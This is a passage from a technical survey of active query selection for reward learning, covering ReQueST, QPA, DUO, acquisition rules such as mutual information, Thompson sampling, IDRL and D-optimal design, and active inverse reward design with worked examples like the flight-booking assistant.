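Here τ is the trajectory, J(τ) is its score on one of the objectives, and p(τ) is its probability under the generative model. A large λ keeps the queries realistic. With λ at zero, the optimizer can construct impossible events that a person may not know how to judge.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on three tasks. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal on a map while avoiding a trap. It started near the goal during training but near the trap in the test. The baselines' queries used trajectories that an agent had carried out in the training environment, either by following the current reward model or by acting at random. Neither baseline's reward model recognized any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered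 the trap.

The map also shows why it helps to choose queries with high predicted rewards. The initial data contained neutral states on the way to the goal and good states inside it, so the reward model extrapolated that going further in the same direction was good too. The first reward-maximizing queries landed in the far corner, and the simulated user labeled them neutral. Maximizing predicted reward does not depend on disagreement, so it can expose an error that the whole ensemble shares, as long as the error makes the predicted reward too high.

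The second task was to classify handwritten digits, with training on 5 to 9 and testing on 0 to 4. The third was a car-racing game with the same starting conditions in training and testing. ReQueST beat the baselines on both tasks. In the game, this was mostly because the baselines' queries rarely showed the car leaving the road.

Reddy and colleagues also compared ReQueST's objectives with drawing queries at random from the generative model, which separates the effect of the objectives from that of the pool. The objectives gave much better results in car racing. In the map and digit tasks they mainly made learning faster, which suggests that much of the improvement there came from the wider pool, while targeting reduced the number of labels needed.

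However, the experiments made that access fairly easy. Reddy and colleagues trained the digit generator on all ten digits, including the five missing from the training task. In the map task, they wrote the movement model by hand and let the optimizer place a query anywhere. In the racing game, they trained the generator on random driving, but the starting conditions did not change. So none of the three tasks tested whether a generator learned only from the training situations could produce useful queries about new ones.

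No objective was best everywhere. Removing the uncertainty objective hurt performance on the digits and the map, while removing the reward-minimizing objective hurt most in car racing. Novelty helped with the digits at first but later produced repetitive queries. The best λ also varied, with unrealistic queries essential on the map and realistic ones working best in car racing. When Reddy and colleagues evaluated the map and digit models under the original training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse, because labels for unfamiliar situations were less useful when those situations never arose.

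Synthesis can also aim for questions that people can answer reliably. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) constructs comparisons between points in a continuous space, such as shades of blue. It accounts for how confidently a person could choose and avoids nearly identical pairs. For text, developers can edit a summary to change its length while keeping its facts, or train a second model to write responses that expose reward errors.

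### Searching for environments where the reward fails

Another approach is to vary the situation and let the current reward determine the behavior. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) does this for a simulated car merging into another lane. The car's reward is a weighted sum of six features, including progress, speed and distance from other cars. A designer chooses weights that work in the environments seen so far, and the system then proposes a new environment where those weights may fail. The designer responds with revised weights rather than a preference between two responses, but the search for informative situations would be similar for preference queries.

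The method treats the designer's weights as evidence about the true ones, because they show only what works in the environments the designer considered. It represents the remaining possibilities with 500 sampled sets of weights. For each candidate environment, it estimates the information gain:

information gain = current uncertainty about the true weights − expected uncertainty after the designer's answer

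Suppose two sets of weights produce the same driving on an empty road, but one makes the car cut in front of another vehicle in traffic. Only the traffic scene gives information about which set is right.

In tests with simulated designers, this method recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. The crowded scenes were often repetitive, and earlier revisions had already dealt with the problems they posed. One informative scene was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward caused a crash.

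He and Dragan also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The study counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions, speeding and driving off the road, and the information-gain method led to rewards with the fewest violations in new environments. Some of the environments that experts rated as the clearest edge cases involved no violation, including several where the car narrowly avoided a collision, so a search for violations alone would have missed them.

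At each step, the method still considered only 64 of the roughly 274,000 development environments, chosen at random, because checking one requires planning the car's route under every sampled set of weights. A type of failure found in one environment in a thousand would appear among those 64 only 6% of the time. The method also assumes that the development environments cover what the car will meet after deployment. For a language model, prompts take the place of environments. A search over prompts could include the two-line post that makes a summarizer pad its answer, but only if the pool of prompts contains such posts.

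### Queries about behavior the policy never shows

A wide pool can also waste labels on behavior the current policy is unlikely to produce. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is why selecting queries by disagreement often performs little better than random selection in simulated control tasks. In a small navigation example, both methods usually asked about movements the current policy was unlikely to make. Because of this mismatch, which they call query-policy misalignment, the answers could improve the reward model overall without helping the policy with its next step.

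Their remedy, QPA, restricts the pool to the policy's most recent trajectories, usually the last ten, and chooses among them at random. It needs only one reward model. The table compares it with PEBBLE, a standard method. They ran PEBBLE with an ensemble of three reward models and chose, from a larger pool, the pairs on which the models disagreed most. A formula supplied the preferences, and the scores are averages over five runs.

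| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE, by disagreement | QPA, from recent behavior | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk, 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah run, 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped run, 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Humanoid stand, 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |

QPA also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience and cuts each labeled clip into many shorter ones, so the table overstates the effect of the pool. But adding only the restricted pool to PEBBLE improved it considerably on the three tasks where Hu and colleagues tried this. QPA did worse when 20% or 50% of its queries came from the policy's whole history instead of the restricted pool. If the pool is very small, though, the clips in a pair may be too similar for the reward model to learn much from them.

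Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound on how wrong the policy's estimates of future reward can be:

average value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error on the states and actions the policy visits, α is the additional error from estimating long-term reward, and γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can contribute up to 1 to the value error. The bound does not include errors on states and actions the policy doesn't visit. But it applies only to the current policy, and further training can lead the policy to states and actions where the reward model is still wrong.

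Older behavior can also be relevant to a policy. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores every stored trajectory by summing the log-probabilities that the current policy assigns to its actions. It discards trajectories with below-average scores and samples the rest into a pool, in proportion to how far above average they are. If the average is −120, a trajectory at −80 is twice as likely to enter the pool as one at −100, regardless of age. DUO then selects uncertain and varied pairs from this pool.

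DUO outperformed QPA on most of the control tasks, though QPA did slightly better on Cheetah run and when the simulated teacher made random mistakes. In a test with one human user and 150 queries per method, a four-legged robot trained with DUO stood and waved a hind leg in all ten evaluations, while one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. DUO discards any pair on which all ensemble members rank the same clip higher, which rules out queries about errors they all share.

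Hu and Feng and colleagues trained and tested their policies on the same tasks, whereas ReQueST had its clearest advantage when the agent's starting point changed, so the results are compatible. Recent behavior is a good source of queries for improving a policy in situations it already encounters, and a wider pool becomes valuable when the policy will face different ones. Repeating the 20% experiment with a changed starting point would show whether a few exploratory queries are worthwhile in that case.

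## Scoring comparisons and choosing which to ask

Acquisition rules are formulas that rank the candidate pool for labeling. Some are designed to make the reward model accurate across the whole pool, and others to find the best responses or collect good training data for the policy. A rule that suits one of these aims can do badly at another.

Most of the formulas start from the ensemble's predictions for a single comparison. Let p_k be the probability, according to member k, that a person will choose the first response, and let p̄ be the average over all members. Entropy measures in bits how uncertain a prediction p leaves the answer:

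H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the answer is certain.

### Entropy, variance and mutual information

The simplest rules need only these predictions:

- predictive entropy = H(p̄)
- variance of the choice probability = average of (p_k − p̄)²
- mutual information = H(p̄) − average of H(p_k)

Suppose an ensemble of four scores three pairs:

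| Pair | Members' predictions | Predictive entropy | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

Predictive entropy gives A and B the same score because it depends only on the average prediction. Ranking by entropy selects the pairs closest to 50–50, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies that uncertainty as aleatoric.

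Mutual information subtracts each member's own uncertainty, leaving the part that comes from disagreement. It equals the expected drop in uncertainty about which member is right. Before anyone labels pair B, the four members are equally credible, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty. If the person picks the first response, the two members that predicted 0.9 become nine times as credible as the other two, and 1.47 bits remain. The opposite answer also leaves 1.47 bits, so the label reduces uncertainty by 0.53 bits either way. A label on pair A doesn't reduce it at all, because either answer leaves all four members equally credible. This rule is also known as Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), and it can score questions about whole reward functions as well as pairs of responses.

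Variance and mutual information usually favor much the same pairs, but mutual information gives more weight to disagreement when predicted probabilities are near 0 or 1. If two ensemble members predict 0.01 and 0.21, the variance is the same as if they predict 0.4 and 0.6, but the mutual information is about three times as high.

None of these rules will select pair C while the pool contains pairs like B, even if all four members are wrong about C, for example because they all learned to reward length.

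### Confidence intervals

Other rules use a range of plausible rewards for each response. In Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the range is the ensemble's average reward plus or minus β times its standard deviation, where β is a number the developer chooses. Comparing the top of one response's range with the bottom of the other's gives the highest and lowest plausible probabilities that the first response wins:

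highest probability = s(upper reward of first − lower reward of second)

lowest probability = s(lower reward of first − upper reward of second)

Here s is the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns a reward gap into a probability. Two rules follow directly:

- InfoMax score = highest probability − lowest probability
- DeltaUCB score = highest probability

InfoMax selects the pair with the widest interval, whereas DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest plausible quality gap. In the example, suppose every member gives the second response in each pair a reward of 0, and β is 1. For pair B, two members give the first response a reward of −2.2 and the others give it 2.2, so the probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. InfoMax scores B at 0.8 and both A and C at zero. DeltaUCB scores A at 0.5 and both B and C at 0.9.

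DeltaUCB can therefore select a pair on which every member agrees, and the answer might expose an error they all share. Exposing such errors is a side effect, because the rule is designed to build training data for a policy. It is based on the hypothesis that a policy learns more from a clear difference in quality between two responses than from the absolute quality of either.

InfoMax calculates each response's range separately, so it can give a high score to a pair even when all members agree on the gap, because some members give both responses higher rewards than other members do. Melikidze and colleagues reduce this problem with the same centering penalty as *RewardUQ*.

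### Looking for the best response

Developers who want the policy to give good answers may not care which of two terrible answers is worse. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, generate 100 responses to each prompt and compare ways of choosing two for labeling. One method, which they call "infomax", picks the pair with the highest variance. (This is the variance rule, not the interval rule above.) They point out that it can use labels on a response that earlier labels have shown to be poor.

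Double Thompson sampling avoids this by choosing two responses that could each be the best:

1. Draw one ensemble member at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Draw again and take the highest-scoring response according to that member.
3. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 2. After a set number of failures, take a random response instead.

Suppose two members score summary X highest and the other two score summary Y highest. People will then compare X with Y, even if the ensemble disagrees much more about a pair of bad summaries. If all four members score X highest, the rule pairs X with a random summary. This gives people some chance to correct the ensemble if X is bad, but a better summary that all the members underrate will be compared only if it happens to be drawn.

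Melikidze and colleagues propose a variant called double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS), which pairs the highest-scoring response from one draw with the lowest-scoring response from another. Like DeltaUCB, DRTS favors pairs with large differences in quality, but its random draws add variety. Of these rules, double Thompson sampling is guaranteed to have an average loss from choosing inferior responses that shrinks toward zero, and InfoMax has a bound on the number of labels needed to find the best response, but neither result guarantees that the reward model will work on new kinds of responses.

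### Counting only uncertainty that can change the policy

A reward model can be uncertain about many things that make no difference to what the policy should do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can take only four steps through a small maze containing a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A rule that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four foods.

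Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), generalizes this reasoning:

1. Draw several reward functions that fit the labels so far, and find a good policy for each.
2. Select the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer should reveal most about that difference.

If G(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect, with later rewards counting for less, the two selection steps are:

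(π₁, π₂) = the two policies with the largest H(G(π₁) − G(π₂))

query = the question q with the largest I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q)

H is again entropy, here of a total reward instead of a yes-or-no answer, and I is mutual information. When uncertainty about the rewards is Gaussian, step 2 simplifies to selecting the difference with the largest variance, and step 3 to selecting the question whose answer would leave the smallest variance.

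Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A formula rated clips of behavior in place of a person. The table shows how far the resulting policies, after 20 queries, fell short of one trained on the true reward.

| Rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
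| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Random queries did slightly better than queries chosen to learn as much as possible about the reward everywhere. IDRL first selected clips near the robot's starting position, then clips from other parts of the corridor as the policy learned to move. It took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the simpler rules, because it kept retraining the candidate policies. In a larger version with neural networks and 1,400 comparisons, IDRL learned faster on average across eight movement tasks but did worse than random selection on a few.

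The better policies did not necessarily come from more accurate reward models. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn reward models that generalize to other environments. In the food example, if moving a wall brought the pear within reach, the robot would have learned nothing about how much the person likes pears. Ignoring irrelevant uncertainty saves labels, but that uncertainty can become relevant when the environment changes, which makes IDRL a risky choice for preventing reward misgeneralization. Lindner and colleagues suggest that future versions could look for policies that do well across a range of environments.

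### Balancing coverage with moderate reward differences

Fisher-information design chooses comparisons by how precisely they would determine the reward model's weights. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, usually the numbers that enter the network's last layer. As Liu and colleagues explain, the Bradley–Terry model then becomes logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the difference between the two responses' features. If d is that difference and p is the predicted probability that the first response wins, the information in a set of comparisons is:

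F = the sum of p(1 − p) d dᵀ

F is the matrix from the last-layer Laplace approximation, with the factors p(1 − p) restored. D-optimal design selects the batch of comparisons that maximizes the determinant of F, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible last-layer weights.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) describes this as a balance between covering the feature space and asking about moderate reward differences. The d dᵀ part grows as the responses become less alike. The p(1 − p) part is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9 and to about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The paper likens a comparison with such a predictable outcome to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

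A comparison can be more informative when the model favors one response than when it's a close call. If the responses differ in only one feature and developers can choose the size of the difference, the information peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the model gives one response a 92% chance of winning. The information falls at smaller gaps because the responses are more alike, and at larger gaps because the answer is more predictable.

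The determinant also accounts for what earlier labels covered. Suppose the summarizer has 1,000 labels on pairs in which the more accurate summary is also longer, and has learned the "accurate + long" reward. With the identity matrix added to F, as in the Laplace example, another pair of that kind would raise the determinant by 0.1%, whereas a pair with a short accurate summary and a long inaccurate one would raise it by 50%. If the model had learned to reward only length, the second pair would still raise it by 21%. A confident prediction lowers the score, but not to zero, so this rule can select pair C if its features differ from those of the labeled pairs.

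Finding the best batch exactly would require checking an enormous number of combinations. Shen and colleagues instead calculate how sensitive the determinant for the whole pool is to each candidate's weight, and choose the candidates with the greatest effect. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets of chatbot comparisons, using existing reward models instead of people to supply the preferences. Two versions of D-optimal design performed best and most consistently. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved results, and comparing responses to different prompts also helped in most cases.

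Like the Laplace approximation, the method can detect only differences that the embedding captures. Shen and colleagues ask whether the best embeddings for representing human values differ from the best ones for generating text.

### Skipping queries below a threshold

When prompts arrive one at a time, a developer can decide for each pair whether a label is worth its cost. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, measure a pair's uncertainty by the same standard deviation as the simplified Laplace approximation. Their algorithm asks for a label only if this exceeds a threshold, Γ:

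ask if √(dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d) > Γ

Here Σ is the matrix from that approximation, λI plus the sum of d dᵀ over the labeled pairs. Each answer reduces the uncertainty of similar pairs, so only a limited number of pairs can exceed the threshold, however many prompts arrive.

Ji and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows at most in proportion to D²/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. D is the number of features, and Δ is the smallest reward gap between a best response and any worse response to the same prompt. Halving Δ can quadruple the labels needed. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that Δ is above zero and that the developer knows Δ. If Δ is unknown, Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values.

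The practical version, ADPO, is much cruder. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats changes in the policy's own log-probabilities as rewards. ADPO requests a label when the predicted reward gap is below 1.5, which means the model gives neither response more than an 82% chance of winning. (One formula in the paper reverses this inequality, but the text and results match the version here.) For more confident predictions, ADPO trains on its own predicted label as if a person had given it.

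ADPO used 32,000 labels from a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons and averaged 59.0 on six language-model benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPO with every label. But it scored lower than DPO on three of the six, including grade-school math. With a threshold of 1.0, ADPO used 16,000 labels, and the model's math score was 20.4, down from 27.9 before preference training.

The choice of queries does not seem to explain the higher average. When Ji and colleagues removed the self-generated labels, training on the selected queries gave averages of at most 58.5, using 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Ordinary DPO had reached 58.6 after about 36,000 labels on unselected queries.

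A single model's prediction of 0.9 on pair C corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2, so ADPO would not request a label for the pair. If the prediction is wrong, training on it would reinforce the error. Skipping labels when the predicted gap is above a threshold is safe only where confident predictions are usually right, and developers cannot assume that outside the region the training data covers.

### A guarantee that depends on the pool

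Two pairs can be equally uncertain while only one needs a label. If the plausible reward gap for one pair runs from 1 to 5, the first response is better wherever the true gap lies in that range. If the range for another pair is −0.3 to 0.5, either response could be better, although the interval is much narrower. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* therefore proposes a rule that takes account of the interval's position:

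remaining uncertainty = half the interval's width − the size of the predicted reward gap

The wide interval scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the narrow one scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the rule selects the narrow one to ask about.

The remaining-uncertainty rule can save many labels. Suppose a pool contains 100 unrelated kinds of comparison, 99 with a true reward gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a rule that uses only width needs about 100 / 0.1² = 10,000 labels, because it keeps selecting all 100 kinds until the hardest is resolved. The remaining-uncertainty rule needs about 100 + 1 / 0.1² = 200, because it stops selecting the easy kinds early.

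The paper's main guarantee applies to a more elaborate algorithm, which works in rounds and stops planning for pairs once their preferred response is clear. With high probability, it learns which response people are more likely to prefer for every pair in the pool. The number of labels depends mainly on this quantity:

ρ* = the smallest achievable value of [the largest (variance of a pair's estimated gap) / (its true gap)²]

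The inner maximum is over all pairs, and the outer minimum is over all ways of dividing the labels among them. The guarantee is instance-dependent: its upper bound on the number of labels needed is lower for an easy pool than for a hard one. Earlier guarantees for this problem covered only the worst case. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of labels any reliable method needs, and the main term of its upper bound matches this up to a constant that depends on the largest true reward gap.

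The assumptions are demanding:

- The reward is a linear function of fixed features.
- People's answers follow the assumed choice formula, such as Bradley–Terry, with a single set of weights.
- The pool is finite and contains no exact ties.
- The developer knows a minimum slope for the choice curve, which determines how many labels to collect at the start.

Fine-tuning a whole language model violates the first assumption, because the features change during training. The paper's experiments on chatbot data keep the features fixed. They test the simpler remaining-uncertainty rule, which had higher held-out accuracy than five alternatives.

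Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the pairs in the pool. If the better summary in each of those pairs were the longer one, a reward based only on length would satisfy the guarantee.

### Matching the rule to the aim

| Aim | Suitable rule | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Settle disagreements within an ensemble | Mutual information or variance | Errors that all members share |
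| Determine the reward across varied responses | D-optimal design | Differences that the features do not record |
| Predict the preferred response for every pair in a fixed pool | Remaining uncertainty | Pairs outside the pool |
| Find the best response to each prompt | Double Thompson sampling | Which of two poor responses is worse |
| Find the best policy for a known environment | IDRL | Rewards that matter only in other environments |
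| Build training data for a policy | DeltaUCB or DRTS | Close calls between good responses |
| Limit labeling as prompts arrive | An uncertainty threshold | Errors on pairs that fall below the threshold |

The table omits predictive entropy because it makes sense mainly when answers are nearly noiseless. For reward misgeneralization, D-optimal design is the most promising of these rules, since it can select an unfamiliar kind of pair even when the reward model's prediction is confident. The pool must still contain such pairs, and a few randomly chosen queries would give some protection against errors that don't show up in the features D-optimal design uses.

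## Active inverse reward design

Most of the acquisition rules above choose which pairs of responses to compare, but a preference query can also ask which of several reward functions is best. This suits tasks such as driving, where engineers often write the reward by hand as a weighted sum of features. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described their process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This tests the weights only in the situations the engineers try, so a weight that makes no difference there can be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

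### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the reward it receives, called the proxy reward, as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In inverse reward design (IRD), a proxy is evidence about the true reward only through the behavior it produces in the training environment.

Suppose a designer trains a robot on maps of grass and dirt, with a proxy reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The maps contain no lava, so the robot would behave the same way whatever weight the designer put on lava. The lava weight in the proxy reward therefore gives no information about whether the designer minds the robot driving into lava.

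IRD assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behavior in training, but sometimes make mistakes:

P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β × V) / Z

Here V is the true reward that an agent optimizing the proxy would earn, on average, in the training environment. The number β is the designer's assumed rationality. At zero the designer writes proxies at random, and at high values the designer almost always writes one of the best. Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over every proxy the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the agent's belief after seeing the proxy:

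P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

Z differs from one candidate true reward to another, so the agent cannot leave it out. Without it, a candidate that assigned a high reward to all behavior would seem likely whichever proxy the designer wrote. But calculating Z exactly requires planning the agent's behavior under every alternative proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a sample of proxies, and the other treats the behavior produced by the designer's proxy as if the designer had demonstrated it.

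"Inverse Reward Design" tested IRD on grid maps. The training maps had no lava, while the test maps had lava on 5% of their squares. The agent drew a set of rewards from its posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the set. It entered lava less often than an agent that treated the proxy as the true reward. In another test, two sensors gave matching terrain readings throughout training but conflicting readings on some squares later. The proxy agent could head for squares that only one sensor identified as the target, while the IRD agent went to the target that both identified. The sensors pose the same problem as accuracy and length in the summarizer's training pairs, and IRD handles it by keeping both explanations in its posterior.

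IRD also helped when the agent had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no feature for lava. It did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target before the reward was calculated.

However, an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold, when they are unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the posterior to be more useful for asking the designer follow-up questions.

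### The flight example

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose those questions. In its example, Alice designs an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (overnight) flight. Her first reward counts only the price, so the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a layover penalty, and the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She stops there, having forgotten about red-eyes. On its next search, the assistant buys a cheap red-eye that she would have paid to avoid.

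The three flights below illustrate this. Suppose the assistant already knows about the $5 layover penalty and considers red-eye penalties of $0 and $3 equally likely. The last two columns give the total cost to Alice, including penalties.

| Flight | Cost if the red-eye penalty is $0 | Cost if it is $3 |
|---|---|---|
| $6, layover, red-eye | 11 | 14 |
| $7, nonstop, red-eye | 7 | 10 |
| $8, layover, daytime | 13 | 13 |

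The nonstop flight is best with either penalty. If Alice can choose among three rewards, one for each flight, and her rationality is 1, she will pick the nonstop one with probability 0.98 if the penalty is $0 and 0.94 if it is $3. That choice therefore lowers the assistant's probability of the $3 penalty only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49.

Active inverse reward design (AIRD) instead offers her a small menu of reward functions, which can all be wrong. Here it offers two that both ignore layovers. One counts only the price and buys the $6 red-eye. The other adds a red-eye penalty of $3 and buys the $8 daytime flight. Alice would rather have the nonstop flight, but she has to choose, and she takes the reward that buys the $8 flight. The probability of this answer under each possible penalty is:

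- P(chooses $8 | penalty $3) = 1 / (1 + exp(13 − 14)) = 0.73
- P(chooses $8 | penalty $0) = 1 / (1 + exp(13 − 11)) = 0.12

The probability of the $3 penalty rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86, which raises the expected penalty from $1.50 to $2.58. Suppose the next search offers a red-eye and an otherwise identical daytime flight that costs $2 more. Before the query, the assistant would have bought the red-eye, because the $2 saving was more than the expected penalty. Now it buys the daytime flight, because the expected penalty is more than $2.

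With two options, the IRD likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the average results of two policies instead of to two responses. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) generalizes this by treating proxy rewards, comparisons, demonstrations and several other kinds of feedback as choices among behaviors.

Small menus help because they reveal how Alice ranks options she would never choose from the full list. If she never makes mistakes, her choice from a menu of ten rewards can reveal only which of the ten is best. Comparing the same rewards two at a time can reveal her whole ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million possible orderings.

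### Choosing the menu

AIRD picks the menu for which Alice's answer has the highest mutual information with the true reward. This is the same rule used earlier for pairs of responses, except that candidate true rewards, weighted by the agent's current belief, replace the ensemble members.

In the flight example, the two-reward menu provides 0.30 bits of information. Adding the reward that leads to buying the nonstop flight would reduce this to 0.02 bits, because Alice would nearly always choose that reward. A menu with only the rewards that lead to buying the $6 and $7 flights would provide no information, because both flights are red-eyes and the unknown penalty cancels out.

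*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould et al., 2024) uses the same criterion to decide where a person should start a demonstration. One of its grid worlds has a "jail" square that the agent can never leave, so every action there is equally good. A competing rule, which selected starting points by uncertainty about actions without subtracting noise, selected only the jail, where demonstrations reveal nothing about the rest of the grid.

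Finding the best menu exactly would take too long. There are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100. Mindermann and colleagues therefore build the menu greedily:

1. Pick one reward from the pool at random.
2. Add the reward that gives the resulting menu the most information.
3. Repeat step 2 until the menu is full.

This takes at most 500 evaluations for the same pool. The agent plans its behavior under all 100 rewards in advance, so the designer doesn't have to wait for planning. The pool limits only the questions the agent can ask, because the posterior can cover a much larger set of possible true rewards. Many rewards lead to identical behavior, so a small pool can represent most of the behaviors worth asking about.

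### Feature queries

Two rewards that differ in many weights may lead to behaviors that are hard to compare, since each is better in some ways. A feature query avoids this by fixing most of the weights, so that the designer sets only one or a few. Mindermann and colleagues imagine a screen where the designer moves sliders and sees how the behavior changes.

The fixed weights determine how much Alice can learn from the slider. Suppose she sets the red-eye penalty and the price counts normally. If the layover penalty is fixed at $5, the assistant picks the $7 flight until the red-eye penalty passes $6, so most slider positions look the same to her. If the layover penalty is fixed at zero, the assistant switches from the $6 red-eye to the $8 daytime flight once the red-eye penalty passes $2, so she has to decide whether avoiding a red-eye is worth $2.

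AIRD picks the adjustable features greedily and tunes the fixed weights by gradient descent, starting from the best of several random settings. To calculate how informative a query is, it limits each adjustable feature's weight to a few values: nine for one adjustable feature, five each for two, and three each for three. Even the slowest settings took only a few seconds per query on one GPU, but the tasks were very small.

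### What the experiments found

Mindermann and colleagues tested AIRD on flight shopping and on a navigation task. Each flight environment offered 100 flights with 20 random numerical features. In the navigation task, the agent moved around a grid with walls and 20 objects, some to approach and others to avoid. The features were the distances to the objects. In most experiments the agent considered a million possible true rewards.

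The agent made 20 queries about a single training environment. The experiment used a formula with rationality 0.5 to simulate the designer's answers, and the agent assumed the same value in its calculations. After each query, the agent planned in 100 random test environments using its average estimate of the reward. The experiment measured the agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it earned than an agent that knew the true reward.

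The passive comparison was ordinary IRD, with every proxy available, repeated 20 times. It did better than small menus on the first query, because a choice from the full list quickly reveals the best training behavior. But small menus reached lower regret after as few as five queries, even when their rewards were chosen at random. In a separate test with menus of five, greedy selection did much better than random menus and IRD, and matched a search through 10,000 random menus. Its lead over random menus grew over time, probably because a random menu rarely helps resolve the little remaining uncertainty.

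The improvement came from both the kind of question and the targeting. Small menus force the designer to choose between options they would otherwise ignore, and targeting made better use of each answer. Repeated IRD was still too uncertain to generalize well after 20 queries, so the form of the question affected the quality of the final reward, at least within that budget.

Feature queries with one adjustable weight also worked well. Choosing which feature to adjust gave much of the benefit, and tuning the fixed weights added more. Larger menus reduced total regret over the 20 queries, but the simulation assumed they were no harder to answer than smaller ones.

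Regret in new environments measures reward misgeneralization more directly than accuracy on held-out comparisons does. But the test environments came from the same random generator as the training environment and had the same 20 features, so the experiments don't show that AIRD can handle a kind of situation missing from training. They do show that it can learn trade-offs that the best behavior in the training environment doesn't reveal.

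### Several environments and cautious planning

If the training flights include no red-eyes, the assistant buys the same ticket whatever its red-eye penalty, and no menu can reveal Alice's preference. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest designing new environments. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, extends AIRD to batches of environments that the agent encounters in use. The method works as follows:

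1. Collect a batch of environments.
2. Choose one menu of rewards that should be informative across the whole batch.
3. Ask the person to pick the best reward separately for each environment, and update the posterior after each answer.
4. After a set number of menus, carry the posterior over to the next batch.

In the meantime, the agent plans cautiously. One version subtracts a multiple of the reward's variance from its average at each step, and another uses the worst of several sampled rewards.

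Liampas compared the batch method with single-environment AIRD on small grid worlds, again with simulated answers. The table shows how many menus and answers each needed. All three batch versions identified the true reward exactly, which AIRD never did, although it performed almost optimally.

| Method | Menus | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIRD, one environment | About 50 | About 50 |
| Batches of 5 environments, 5 menus each | 6 | 30 |
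| Batches of 5 environments, 1 menu each | 3 | 15 |
| Batches of 10 environments, 3 menus each | 1 | 10 |

Counting answers measures human effort more fairly than counting menus, because each menu needs a separate answer in every environment. The saving is still considerable, and comes from seeing the same rewards in different situations. When Liampas tried one answer for the whole batch, the posterior did not concentrate on any reward, since a reward can be best in one environment and worst in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) also treats environments separately. Designers write one proxy reward for each environment, and the method combines these proxies using the IRD likelihood.

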